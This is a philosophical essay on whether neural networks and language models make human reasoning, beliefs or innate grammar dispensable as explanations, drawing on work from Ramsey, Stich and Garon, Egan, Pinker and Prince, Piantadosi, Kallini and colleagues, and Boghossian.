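Paul and Patricia Churchland, the best-known defenders of eliminating beliefs and desires from psychology, distrust evidence from introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that what people find when they look inward may depend largely on the theory of mind they grew up with, much as people who believed in demons or crystal heavenly spheres "saw" them. Psychology experiments have also found that people's reports about their own minds can be unreliable. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's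 description of its own arithmetic included carrying a 1, a step it had not performed.

However, Haiku did add the numbers, and its report was wrong only about how. People's reports on their own reasoning might be unreliable in the same limited way. If so, introspection is poor evidence about the mechanism but still decent evidence that people draw conclusions.

A modest amount of independent evidence would make a large difference. If that evidence were five times as probable if the capacity exists as if it doesn't, belief that had dropped to 0.64 would climb back to 0.90. But introspection doesn't seem to favour a *distinct* capacity in this way, because drawing a conclusion would presumably feel much the same whether a soul or a mechanism did the reasoning. Evidence from brain damage doesn't favour one either, because it suggests that particular parts of the brain do the reasoning. So the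 independent evidence mostly supports the ordinary ability to reason, which parsimony gave no reason to doubt.

### Whether people could work that way

The calculation also depends on the 0.5 probability that people would produce the behaviour without a distinct capacity. Networks don't directly provide that figure, because they show only that something can produce the behaviour without such a capacity.

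*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) uses this distinction to argue that language models can provide "how-possibly" explanations even if their structure is nothing like that of the human mind. Such an explanation shows how something could come about, without showing that it did come about that way. The models' success is therefore a good test of impossibility claims, such as the claim that nobody could learn a language without innate grammar, but it is much weaker evidence about how people actually learn one.

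An aeroplane, for example, flies without flapping its wings. This shows that flight doesn't require flapping, but it is hardly a reason to doubt that herons flap. A heron has no engine, so the way an aeroplane flies isn't a plausible explanation of how a heron flies.

Suppose that if people lacked a distinct capacity, there would be a 10 per cent chance that their brains contained a mechanism as good as a network's. With such a mechanism, the probability of the behaviour would be 0.9, and without one it would stay at 0.01. The probability of the behaviour without the capacity would then be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.1, and belief in the capacity would fall only from 0.99 to 0.90. For the behaviour to have the probability of 0.5 used in the earlier calculation, the chance of a suitable mechanism in the brain would have to be about 55 per cent.

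That estimate may well be fair, or even low. The brain is an enormous network of cells, and the mechanism wouldn't have to resemble a language model in detail. But the estimate has to be based on what we know about brains as well as on what networks can do, so the dispensability argument needs some evidence about people, though less than the same-process claim does.

### Whether the networks owe their success to human reasoners

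The needle, groove and horn of a gramophone completely explain how it plays violin music. Nobody concludes from this that violin music could have existed without violinists, because a violinist made the recording.

Language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including proofs, legal judgments and everyday arguments. If a distinct capacity of reason produced that writing, then it also contributed indirectly to what the models do. In that case, the models would not be examples of reasoning-like behaviour that arose without that capacity.

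A defender of the dispensability argument can answer that people wrote the proofs in the training text by mechanism alone. They may have, but the argument was supposed to make that probable, so the defender can't assume it when interpreting the networks. The objection only means that a model trained on the text is not an independent test of whether reasoning-like behaviour can arise without a distinct capacity. It doesn't prove that writing the text required one.

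A better answer is that not all of the success comes from imitation. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model learns from its own attempts when a checking program accepts them, and these may include arguments that no person has written. The proofs of late 2026 are hard to explain as copying, since no one had written them before.

But developers normally apply this training to a model that has already learned from human text, and people also chose the problems and wrote the checker. A checker such as Lean supplies the standard of valid proof from outside the model. The models may have gone well beyond what people taught them, but their training still depended on people.

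Other systems learn without human examples. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, was given the rules of chess but no human games. It played against itself, learned from the results, and became stronger than any human player. The small networks that discovered the Clock and Pizza methods learned only from sums and their answers, with no human explanation of how to add. In both cases, mechanisms acquired methods that nobody had shown them. Evolution might likewise have acted as a rough check on human reasoning, since an ancestor who often drew the wrong conclusion about where the lions were would have left fewer descendants.

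This reply refutes the claim that networks can only reproduce human reasoning, but its examples, chess and sums, are narrow. A system that learned to argue about train timetables, medical symptoms and geometry without any human text would be a far better example. Language models learn from human text, so the strongest evidence that a mechanism can reason about almost anything comes from the systems that depend most on what people have written.

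Defenders sometimes add that people also learn from others, and Gilestro makes this point against critics who dismiss models because of their training data. This is a fair reply, since nobody thinks less of a mathematician for having read textbooks, but it doesn't fully answer the present objection. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and people can't all have learned to reason from earlier reasoners' arguments, because the first reasoners had none to learn from.

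### A network that knows dogs have fur

Undercutting can't establish that a capacity doesn't exist. Ramsey, Stich and Garon's *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) is the best-known attempt to draw that stronger conclusion from neural networks. Connectionism uses neural networks to study the mind, and folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires.

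Ramsey and colleagues begin with witches, a simple example of the dispensability argument. People once blamed witches for various local disasters, but gradually found better explanations for most of these disasters. Since witches were no longer needed to explain anything, sensible people concluded that there were none.

A better theory does not always show that the things the old theory described don't exist. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus did not show that there are no planets. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding when a new theory eliminates what the old one described. They recommend looking for something in the new theory that we could identify with it, and they admit that the result is a judgment call. Modern medicine, for example, contains nothing that we could identify with a witch. To eliminate beliefs, they therefore had to show that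 nothing in a successful network would look like a belief.

They argue that folk psychology is committed to what they call propositional modularity, which has three parts:

- Beliefs are functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and have forgotten nothing else.
- Beliefs are semantically interpretable, meaning that each is about something. Henry's is about the keys.
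- Beliefs have effects, both on other beliefs and on what people do.

Together these imply that one belief can be active while another is inactive. In one example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He might have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Folk psychology assumes that there is a fact about which he used. If there is no such fact, there is also no fact about which premises he drew his conclusion from, so the example matters for reasoning as well as for belief.

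Older computer models of memory fit this description. In a typical one, each proposition has its own labelled point in a diagram, so a researcher can delete "cats have paws" without changing the other propositions.

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. They gave it 16 propositions, ten true and six false, each encoded as a row of 16 ones and zeros. In "Dogs have fur", "dogs" was 11000011 and "have fur" was 00001111. An output near 1 meant "true" and an output near 0 meant "false". A standard learning procedure adjusted the connections until every true proposition produced an output above 0.9 and every false one an output below 0.1.

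The network also did more than memorise the list. It correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although neither had been among its examples.

Ramsey and colleagues say that the information that dogs have fur is not located in any particular part of the network. Each answer depends on many connections, all of which also contribute to other answers. We therefore can't sensibly ask whether the information about dogs' fur had any part in the answer about cats' legs.

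They then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". In the older kind of model, the two would have differed by a single extra item. Here the differences were spread across the network, and none of them was the new belief. Networks trained on other slightly different lists would differ too, though all would store the information that dogs have fur. They share no feature that connectionist theory can describe and that explains this. Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a real psychological kind, but from the network builder's point of view the corresponding networks don't form a kind at all.

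Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if networks of this sort turn out to be the best account of human belief and memory, then beliefs no more exist than phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. They don't claim that the networks are the best account. They also require that the information be spread through the network, with no hidden unit standing for anything in particular, and that the network be a theory of the mind itself, not of how the brain carries out some more familiar psychology.

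This argument would rebut the view that people have beliefs, not just undercut it, because it depends on what is inside people. It therefore also depends on the claim that the network and people use the same process, at least for memory. A network that behaved like a person but used a different process would not show that people lack beliefs.

### What would count as finding a belief

Ramsey and colleagues considered several places where the network's beliefs might be found. One was the pattern of activity in the four hidden units. When Network A received "Dogs have fur", the units settled at 21, 75, 73 and 12 per cent, and each proposition had its own pattern. But a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the proposition, whereas people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Another candidate for a lasting belief was the network's disposition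 to produce the pattern. Dispositions do last, but Ramsey and colleagues objected that they can't be separated from one another, so it still makes no sense to say that one was active and another wasn't.

The last possibility was a separate encoding that nobody had noticed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system could still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such an encoding in networks would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that this was likely.

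Researchers now have much better tools for looking inside neural networks. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to predict the output of a system of interacting agents. As a network got better at predicting, its estimates about different agents came to occupy separate parts of its internal activity. The researchers then replaced the estimate about one agent with one from a different sequence, left the other unchanged, and compared the network's predictions with those an ideal reasoner would make from the altered estimates. They report that they could change the estimates one at a time.

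The Dallas experiment is even closer to Clouseau's case. Researchers found that two routes contributed to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer, and changed the answer by interfering with one of them. So it makes sense to ask which piece of information led a network to its answer, even when the network's individual units respond to many unrelated things.

These results damage the 1990 argument, but they don't quite supply the lasting beliefs that Ramsey and colleagues said were missing, because both concern information that is active while the network is working. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws much the same distinction. Active judgments would be in a network's activity, and standing beliefs, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in its weights. He hopes for systems that log all of a network's most relevant beliefs and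 goals over time, and thinks at least partial progress should be possible. He also accepts that the concepts of belief and desire may be too crude and need refining, which would revise them rather than eliminate them.

### Whether beliefs need a place of their own

One can also accept that nobody can find a separate belief in Network A but deny that this matters, because a theory of how the network stores information might supplement an explanation in terms of beliefs rather than compete with it.

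Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, makes the most careful case for this. Ramsey and colleagues argue that because no separate part of the network represents a given proposition, the representation of that proposition has no effects. Egan points out that this follows only if spread-out representations can't have effects, and that Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for this.

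Egan compares a belief to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. In genetics, the gene is a single item with a definite effect. The chemical structure that realizes it may have no special place in the laws of biochemistry, but this doesn't cast doubt on the claim that the gene causes the disease. Similarly, a belief can be a single item in everyday psychology even if what realizes it looks like an arbitrary tangle to someone who builds networks. Egan also mentions a very simple network, built by the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which a researcher can add or remove one piece of information even though the network stores it in a distributed way. It is disputed whether the separable parts of that network are truly distributed.

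Egan then argues that when people say someone believes something, they commit themselves only to the folk-psychological view that beliefs are internal states with contents and effects. Children can explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires by the age of six or seven, and there is no sign that they have views about how the brain stores information. Folk psychology could still turn out to be false. If Martian scientists were moving a robot's limbs and producing its speech by remote control, the robot might behave exactly like a person, but its behaviour would not come from any beliefs of its own. Learning about the Martians would be a reason to stop attributing beliefs to the robot, while learning that its memory was distributed would not.

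This seems the best reply to the 1990 argument, and it also applies to reasoning. If someone reasons that the train wasn't running, so the butler is lying, the thought about the train must have made a difference to the conclusion, but it need not be stored separately from their other thoughts.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a belief makes a difference to an action if the person would not have acted the same way without it, as Stich explains in *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991). Someone who sees a car crash and calls for help would not have called without believing that there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur. Applying this test does not require finding either belief inside the network.

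Stich replied with the example of Clouseau. Suppose that Clouseau's belief about the train led him to his conclusion, while his belief about the hotel stayed in the background. Without the train belief, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test gives the wrong result. This is a good objection to the test, but there may still be a fact about which belief Clouseau used. A burnt-out fuse can cause a blackout even if a falling tree would have brought down the power line a minute later. To find out which belief he used, one has to trace what actually happened, as researchers did with the two routes to Austin.

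According to Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Clark later went further and denied that folk psychology treats beliefs as straightforward causes. Clark instead required that a believer be able to recognise past mistakes in applying a concept and have conscious experiences that involve it. Stich objected that his cat surely could not recognise such mistakes, yet several members of his family would insist that it has beliefs. He added that philosophers, himself included, should do research to find out what ordinary people think about beliefs, rather than make claims about it from the armchair.

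### Stich's change of mind

By 1991 Stich also doubted that the conclusion of the 1990 argument would follow even if all the criticisms of folk psychology were right. Getting from "much of what people say about beliefs is false" to "there are no beliefs" requires an account of when a word in a mistaken theory refers to nothing.

On one account, a word in a theory refers to whatever fits nearly all of the theory's descriptions. Stich points out that, on a strict version of this account, even a few mistakes in the theory would mean that the thing it describes didn't exist. Almost every theory contains some mistakes, so almost nothing that scientists now believe in would exist.

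On the opposite account, a word keeps referring to whatever people were in contact with when they introduced it, however wrong they were about it. But then it is hard to see how we could ever conclude that something people had named doesn't exist. Phlogiston, for example, might exist and be what we now call oxygen.

In 1990 Stich and his colleagues had assumed that the truth lay somewhere in between. He now thought that there was often no truth to find. Philosophers test accounts of reference against people's intuitions, and those intuitions give no clear answer when a theory is seriously wrong. If so, "beliefs do not exist" may be neither true nor false. He described this as an empirical claim that he didn't yet have the data to defend properly. Even if it were true that beliefs do not exist, he thought it would matter very little, because it would reflect only the rather arbitrary way our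 language connects words with things.

This may be too pessimistic about clear cases, since hardly anyone hesitates to say that witches don't exist. But reasoning isn't a clear case. Suppose research shows that people often reach a conclusion first and find the premises afterwards, or that what feels like logic is frequently association. Many people would say we had been wrong about how reasoning works, but few would say that nobody had ever worked out that a train had gone. Elimination would be the natural verdict only if the replacement theory contained nothing that even roughly corresponded to getting from premises to a conclusion, and no network or brain study has come close to showing that.

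### The same argument against language models

The dispensability argument against human reason has the same form as an argument that critics of AI use to deny that language models have minds. They say that a model only predicts the next token and that this explains everything it writes, so there is no need to suppose that it believes or reasons. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines this argument and a related one based on models' mistakes.

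The argument from mistakes has been called the robustness strategy. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everybody else's, the tutor will suspect memorisation or cheating. Similarly, a model that fails on small variations of a problem may never have had the capacity its earlier successes suggested.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this can be good evidence, but warn that there may be better explanations of a failure. Models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry" partly because they received the word in chunks, not letter by letter. Models have also failed on an altered version of an old riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash, his son goes to hospital, and the surgeon, who is the boy's mother, says, "That boy is my son." Models still answered that the surgeon was the mother when the riddle stated that the mother had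 died in the crash. But people make similar slips, and nobody infers that they can't reason. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although the Ark was Noah's.

The argument from next-token prediction is an example of what Grzankowski and colleagues call the etiological strategy, which appeals to how a model came about or how it produces its output. This strategy can be used to claim that mental states are unnecessary as an explanation. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that this claim succeeds only if the explanations with and without mental states compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the one without mental states is better.

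The first test is harder to pass than it looks. Predicting the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is itself a small logical task, so a model could be both predicting the next word and drawing a conclusion, just as a person's neurons can be firing while she adds. Kim's exclusion argument is meant to show that explanations at different levels do compete, but it would apply to people as much as to models. One explanation does sometimes make another unnecessary. For example, Grzankowski and colleagues grant that a model's training on human descriptions of experience plausibly explains why it describes experiences, with no need for it to have any. Imitation doesn't explain a correct new proof in the same way, because copying how mathematicians write does not make a proof valid.

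On the second test, the explanation without mental states is usually simpler, but simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good, and here they aren't. "It multiplied some matrices" is true of everything a model writes, sensible or not, so we can't use it to predict what the model will be able to do. We can use "It can work out what other people believe" to predict this, and further tests could show it to be wrong. Similarly, all human behaviour is matter in motion, but knowing this doesn't help us predict what a particular person will do.

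Both tests apply equally to the argument that a mechanism in the brain makes human reasoning unnecessary. The mechanism and the capacity to reason don't obviously compete. And if we described the mechanism without mentioning reasoning, we would have trouble predicting that someone who learns of a later train will put away the phone. Anyone who says that matrix multiplication makes a model's reasoning unnecessary, but that neurons don't make human reasoning unnecessary, therefore needs to give a reason for treating the two differently.

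It may be possible to deny that models reason without denying that people do. One way is to argue that models have the wrong kind of history, and not merely that their reasoning is superfluous. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text can't express an intention to communicate, since its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. People do have that history, so the argument would not apply to them. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may well learn to represent what its readers want, especially when its training rewards answers that people prefer, and that nobody yet knows which histories a mind requires. Another difference is that models learned from human text, while people originally did not. This weakens the inference from a model's fluent argument to a capacity behind it, especially when people have often written that argument down.

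Refuting the claim that reasoning is superfluous doesn't prove that models reason. Grzankowski and colleagues defend only the cautious attribution of fairly undemanding states, such as beliefs and desires, and they say rational deliberation may demand considerably more.

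## The dispute over grammar as a test of the argument

Linguists have debated a dispensability argument about grammar for forty years. Noam Chomsky and the school he founded, generative linguistics, hold that speakers have an unconscious system of rules in their minds and that children could not acquire it without some inborn knowledge of what human languages are like. In the 1980s, critics pointed to a small neural network for verbs that seemed to manage without such rules or knowledge, and in 2023 they made the same case with large language models.

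### A network that learned the past tense

Children learning English usually start by saying "came" and "went" correctly. Later they say "comed" or "wented", and after a few years they go back to the right forms. They can also add the regular ending to an invented verb, such as "rick". Psychologists took this as strong evidence that children learn a rule, since nobody had ever said "ricked" to them.

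In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described a network that made similar mistakes. It had 460 input units for the sound of a verb and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense, with a connection from every input to every output. Each unit stood for a pattern across three neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel between two consonants of a certain type. Output unit i added up the weights of its connections from the active inputs to get a total, netᵢ, and switched on with probability

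1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(netᵢ − θᵢ)/T)),

where θᵢ is the unit's threshold and T sets how random the network is. If a unit stayed off when it should have been on, the training procedure slightly raised the weights from the active inputs and lowered the threshold. If it came on wrongly, the procedure did the reverse.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 more, most of them regular, and trained it on the full list 190 times. The network soon did well on the common irregular verbs, then favoured forms like "comed" for about twenty rounds before recovering. When tested on 86 verbs it had not been trained on, it got over 90 per cent of the sound features right. It produced "wept" for "weep", and both "clinged" and "clung" for "cling".

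The network contains no statement of the rule "add -ed". Rumelhart and McClelland compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a rule but comes from balls of wax pressing against one another. They concluded that a child need not work out what the rules are, "nor even that there are rules". This is a dispensability argument on a small scale. Errors like "comed" had been the evidence for a rule in the child's mind, and a mechanism without one made the same errors.

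### What Pinker and Prince found

In 1988 Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, took the network seriously as a theory of children and went through it in detail. They found several specific failures:

- It could not represent some words. The Australian language Oykangand has *albal*, "straight", and *albalbal*, "ramrod straight". Both break up into the same set of three-sound pieces, so the network could not tell them apart.
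- It could not give different past tenses to verbs that sound alike, such as "ring" (rang) and "wring" (wrung). It also had no way to explain why a baseball player "flied out" and never "flew out". English speakers treat that verb as coming from the noun "fly ball", and verbs made from nouns are regular.
- It did badly on new regular verbs. For 24 out of 72 it failed to give a single, correct answer. It had no clear answer at all for "jump" or "soak", and it offered "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour".
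- It could learn to turn a word back to front, "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to leave the word alone. No human language forms words by reversing them.

The third failure depends a little on how one counts. Rumelhart and McClelland note that the right form was among the network's stronger candidates for 12 of those 24 verbs, and that young children in a well-known experiment added the regular ending to invented verbs only 51 per cent of the time. Pinker and Prince reply that any adult can produce the past tense of "soak", and that a theory of how children learn has to explain how they reach adult ability.

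Pinker and Prince's most damaging point concerns the dip in performance, which was supposed to be the network's great success. The dip began exactly when the training list changed from 20 per cent regular verbs to 80 per cent. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that they had exaggerated the change, but argued that young children's vocabularies do grow suddenly. Pinker and Prince also sketched a system of explicit, competing rules that gain strength with use, which would go through a similar phase. So even a genuine match with children would not have favoured the network over rules.

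These failures ruled out the 1986 network as a model of how children learn, but they didn't prove that children have rules, because a better network might avoid them. In a later paper defending networks, McClelland and Patterson argue that a rule should be acquired suddenly and apply regardless of a verb's sound, whereas children acquire the regular past tense gradually and are sensitive to sound. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, say that even much more powerful networks don't reproduce the imbalance in children's mistakes. English-speaking children wrongly regularise verbs in perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of cases, but make the opposite mistake, such as "wang" for "winged", only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

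Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the dispute. The network's existence could not settle it, and both sides ended up arguing about which errors children make, how often, and in what order.

### Piantadosi's argument

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi revived the argument on a much larger scale. Piantadosi's 2023 preprint held that language models undermine "virtually every strong claim" that language is innate, a phrase that the published version tones down. The argument in Piantadosi (2024), *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language*, goes roughly like this:

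1. Language models write fluent, grammatical text, including constructions that linguists had considered very hard to learn.
2. Their makers built in none of the grammatical principles that generative linguists had said were necessary.
3. Generative linguists had argued, sometimes in the form of a proof, that nobody could learn a language without such constraints. That argument was therefore wrong.
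4. A trained model is itself a theory of language.
5. It does far better than any generative theory at predicting what people say and accept. So the principles it relies on, such as probability and memory for a vast number of phrases, are the most promising ones for explaining human language.

A standard example of a hard construction is the yes-or-no question formed from "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain". Moving the first "is" to the front gives the ungrammatical "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?" Chomsky argued that children avoid this mistake because they are born expecting sentences to have a nested structure. ChatGPT also formed the question correctly.

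The fourth step sounds odd, since a model is billions of numbers and a theory is usually something one can write down. Piantadosi imagines a physicist who doesn't know whether a force weakens with distance or with distance squared. The physicist can write F = α/r + (1 − α)/r² and find the α that best fits the measurements. If α comes out near 0, the measurements support the second theory, so fitting a number is a way of choosing between theories. On Piantadosi's view, training a language model likewise chooses among an enormous range of possible theories, although it is hard to tell which one has been chosen.

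I think the third step is where the argument is strongest, and the fifth is where it weakens.

The fifth moves from what works in a machine to what happens in people. Critics objected that this affirms the consequent. Piantadosi replied in a postscript that he never meant the argument as a deduction, and that science usually supports theories by their successful predictions. The reply is fair, but if a model was trained to predict human sentences, its success at predicting them is only weak evidence for it as a theory of speakers.

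Researchers have also found grammatical structure inside the models, which makes it harder to conclude that people have no mental grammar. Millière and Buckner describe tests with phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb must agree with "keys" although "cabinet" is closer. Models trained only on text with subject and verb side by side still got agreement right when many words separated the two. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, its agreement got worse, so the model was using that information. Piantadosi accepts that models may contain something like the principles linguists have proposed, in an unfamiliar form, and says only that these principles needn't be innate. This is evidence that a system can learn grammatical structure, and it gives little reason to doubt that speakers have such structure.

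### Existence proofs and the amount of text

Kodner and colleagues object first that the models were trained on far too much text. Children speak largely grammatically by about age three, after hearing only a tiny fraction as much language. Piantadosi concedes this gap but predicts that small design changes will close it.

The size of the gap matters because Chomsky's best-known argument, the poverty of the stimulus, is about children. What children hear fits many possible grammars, yet they reliably arrive at the right one, without the errors the others would produce. So, the argument goes, they must start with inborn constraints specific to grammar. Millière and Buckner conclude that large models cast doubt on the claim that syntax can't be learned from data even in principle, but don't directly challenge Chomsky's argument, because children learn under such different conditions.

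In 2023 ChatGPT also failed some tests that English speakers pass easily. People accept "the person that Mary met and that John will talk to", but not "the person that Mary met and that John will talk to Ed". Given a longer pair of this kind, ChatGPT preferred the one people reject. A later model might pass after reading even more text, but that would not answer the objection, which is about what a learner can pick up from the amount of language a child hears.

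Kodner and colleagues also appeal to mathematical results on learning. No method can learn every computable pattern from a practical amount of data, so anything that learns quickly must favour some patterns over others. Transformers evidently do, as one experiment showed. Researchers trained networks on a few examples that fitted both a rule about nested structure and a rule about linear order. Transformers learned the nested rule, while some other networks learned the linear one. Kodner and colleagues suggest that such a bias is a form of inborn grammar, but it could be more general, since a preference for nested patterns might also help with plans or melodies. The mathematics supports inborn constraints of some kind, but not necessarily the inborn grammar that Chomsky's argument needs.

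They are also wary of treating a model's success as an existence proof, a demonstration that a system of this type can do the task at all. In a popular grammar test, two thirds of the sentences on subject-verb agreement have the subject and verb next to each other, and in the rest the leftmost noun is always the subject. A model could get full marks on these sentences by making every verb agree with the first noun, with no grasp of structure.

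Even a real success may come about in more than one way, as with Guest and Martin's clocks, so Kodner and colleagues also conclude that we learn more from a model's failures than from its successes. This is right if the question is whether people work the same way as the model. But if someone has claimed that a thing is impossible, one real success refutes the claim, however many other models fail.

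### Languages that nobody could speak

Chomsky also objects, in a passage Piantadosi quotes, that a theory that allows for everything explains nothing. He compares language models to a physicist whose whole theory is "Anything goes". If a network would learn an impossible language as readily as English, its success with English does little to explain why human languages are the way they are. Pinker and Prince made an early version of this objection with their point about reversed words.

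Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained separate copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, on English and on altered versions of it. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed scheme. In others they reversed all or part of the sentence, or put the marker for a singular or plural verb exactly four words after the verb. Human languages don't seem to have rules that depend on counting words in this way. The researchers compared how well each copy predicted the language it was trained on throughout training.

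The copies trained on more natural versions learned more efficiently. Random shuffling made the biggest difference, but that proves little, because random order is harder for any learner to predict. The reversed and counting versions made a much smaller difference, but those results are more interesting. Reversing a text destroys no information, so a perfect learner would do equally well in both directions, and any gap reflects the network's own biases.

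Later studies with more languages had less clear results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues, in *Anything Goes?* (2025), tested GPT-2 on twelve languages and found that it could largely distinguish real languages from their impossible versions. Imry Ziv and colleagues, in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), tried a wider range of alterations and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the real and the impossible version equally easily.

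So the networks have some preference for human-like languages, which counts against Chomsky's blunter claim that they have none. But the preference is weak and depends on how the language is altered, which counts against the idea that networks learn as children do, if children can't learn the altered languages. Piantadosi doubts that there is much here to explain. Many supposed universals of language have exceptions, and he suggests that the needs of communication and the way cultures pass languages on may account for the patterns that remain.

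### The argument among linguists since 2025

In 2025 the *Italian Journal of Linguistics* published an article by Cristiano Chesi on whether generative linguistics was in crisis, together with replies. Ramchand (2025) distinguishes Chesi's complaint from Piantadosi's. Chesi mainly wants generative linguists to state their theories precisely enough to compete with language models on a standard set of data, while Piantadosi says the models refute core principles of generative linguistics. Someone could accept the first complaint and reject the second, since a vague theory may still be true.

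Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, argues that the crisis in generative linguistics has little to do with rigour and reflects generative linguists' limited social ambitions. If so, a theory's loss of prestige is poor evidence about what is in speakers' heads.

Futrell and Mahowald take a middle position in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), the article that prompted their exchange with 25 commentators. They reject the view that networks merely approximate patterns and so have nothing to teach linguists, because the models learn nontrivial aspects of linguistic structure. They also don't want to discard decades of linguistic theory just because engineers didn't need it. Their position seems sensible. Engineers can do without a theory of grammar for the same reason a child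 can, and this has no bearing on whether the theory describes what the child learns.

### What carries over to reasoning

The dispute runs together claims of different strength, and each has a counterpart in the argument about reason.

| Claim about grammar | Counterpart about reasoning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing can learn grammar without built-in grammatical principles. | Nothing can produce good arguments without a distinct capacity of reason. | One system that does it without them, on any amount of data |
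| Nothing can learn grammar from what a child hears without such principles. | Nothing can learn to argue well from one person's experience without such a capacity. | One system that does it on that much data |
| Children have such principles. | People have such a capacity. | Evidence about people |

Language models have refuted, or very nearly refuted, the top row's claim about grammar. The proofs of late 2026 do much the same to the matching claim about reasoning, unless the human reasoning in the training text counts as help. Both claims in the middle row are still open, because the leading models learn from vastly more text than anyone could read. No network by itself can refute the claims in the bottom row, but it can remove a reason for believing them. That matters a great deal to someone who had no other reason, but generative linguists do have others, such as the errors that children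 never make.

The parallel isn't perfect, because a mental grammar is a hypothesis about something hidden. English speakers say "flied out" without being able to explain why, and linguists propose rules to account for it. If linguists found a better explanation, they could drop the rules, and speakers would notice nothing. Some theories of reasoning are like this too. A psychologist might propose that people unconsciously apply the rules of formal logic, and a network could make that proposal unnecessary.

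But people also reason out loud. A woman says that the last train has gone because it is past eleven. Her friend points out that this is the Sunday timetable, and the woman takes her conclusion back. A rival explanation could make a hidden rule redundant, because the rule was only a hypothesis to explain other behaviour. It can't make this exchange redundant, because we can observe the exchange itself. The rival explanation might still show that the woman's stated reason wasn't what led her to the conclusion, since people are often wrong about that.

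People judge both sentences and arguments, but by different standards. If all English speakers started saying "goed", it would become correct English, but a wet lawn still wouldn't prove that it had rained, even if everyone drew that conclusion. So a network that perfectly predicted which sentences people accept would have captured most of what there is to know about which sentences are grammatical, while one that perfectly predicted which arguments people accept could still be wrong about which arguments are good.

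## Whether reasoning requires responding to reasons

Some philosophers hold that a network could accept every good argument and reject every bad one without reasoning. On their view, a person who reasons reaches conclusions *because* they follow from the premises.

Suppose a logic teacher always prints valid arguments on blue paper and invalid ones on white. A pupil who notices this can get full marks without reading the arguments. He tracks validity: as long as the teacher keeps using the colors this way, he reliably accepts arguments whose conclusions follow and rejects the rest. But he isn't responding to reasons, because he never accepts a conclusion because its premises support it. If people respond to reasons and a mechanism can only track validity, the identity argument fails however good the network's answers are.

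### A tortoise that won't draw the conclusion

It is surprisingly hard to say what drawing a conclusion consists of, as Lewis Carroll showed in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue of 1895. The Tortoise accepts two statements from geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise then challenges Achilles to make him accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, has Achilles write it in his notebook, and still doesn't accept Z. So Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

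The usual lesson is that a reasoner must at some point move from the premises to the conclusion, and that adding another premise cannot replace this step. The reasoner uses a rule of inference to take the step, rather than treating it as another premise to believe.

A machine such as a proof checker makes the move easily, because its makers built it to apply its basic rules, not to store them as further premises. Carroll's puzzle might therefore seem to favour the mechanism, but reasoning may require something more, since the pupil with the blue paper also makes the right moves.

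### The taking condition

In *What is inference?*, Paul Boghossian (2012) proposes that a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that. This is the taking condition. In one of his examples, he wakes and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he infers that they are wet. For this to be an inference, the earlier thoughts must do more than cause the later one. A habitual depressive's thought "I am having so much fun" may directly cause him to think that there is so much suffering in the world, but he hasn't inferred the second thought from the first. Boghossian's explanation is that he doesn't take the first to support the second.

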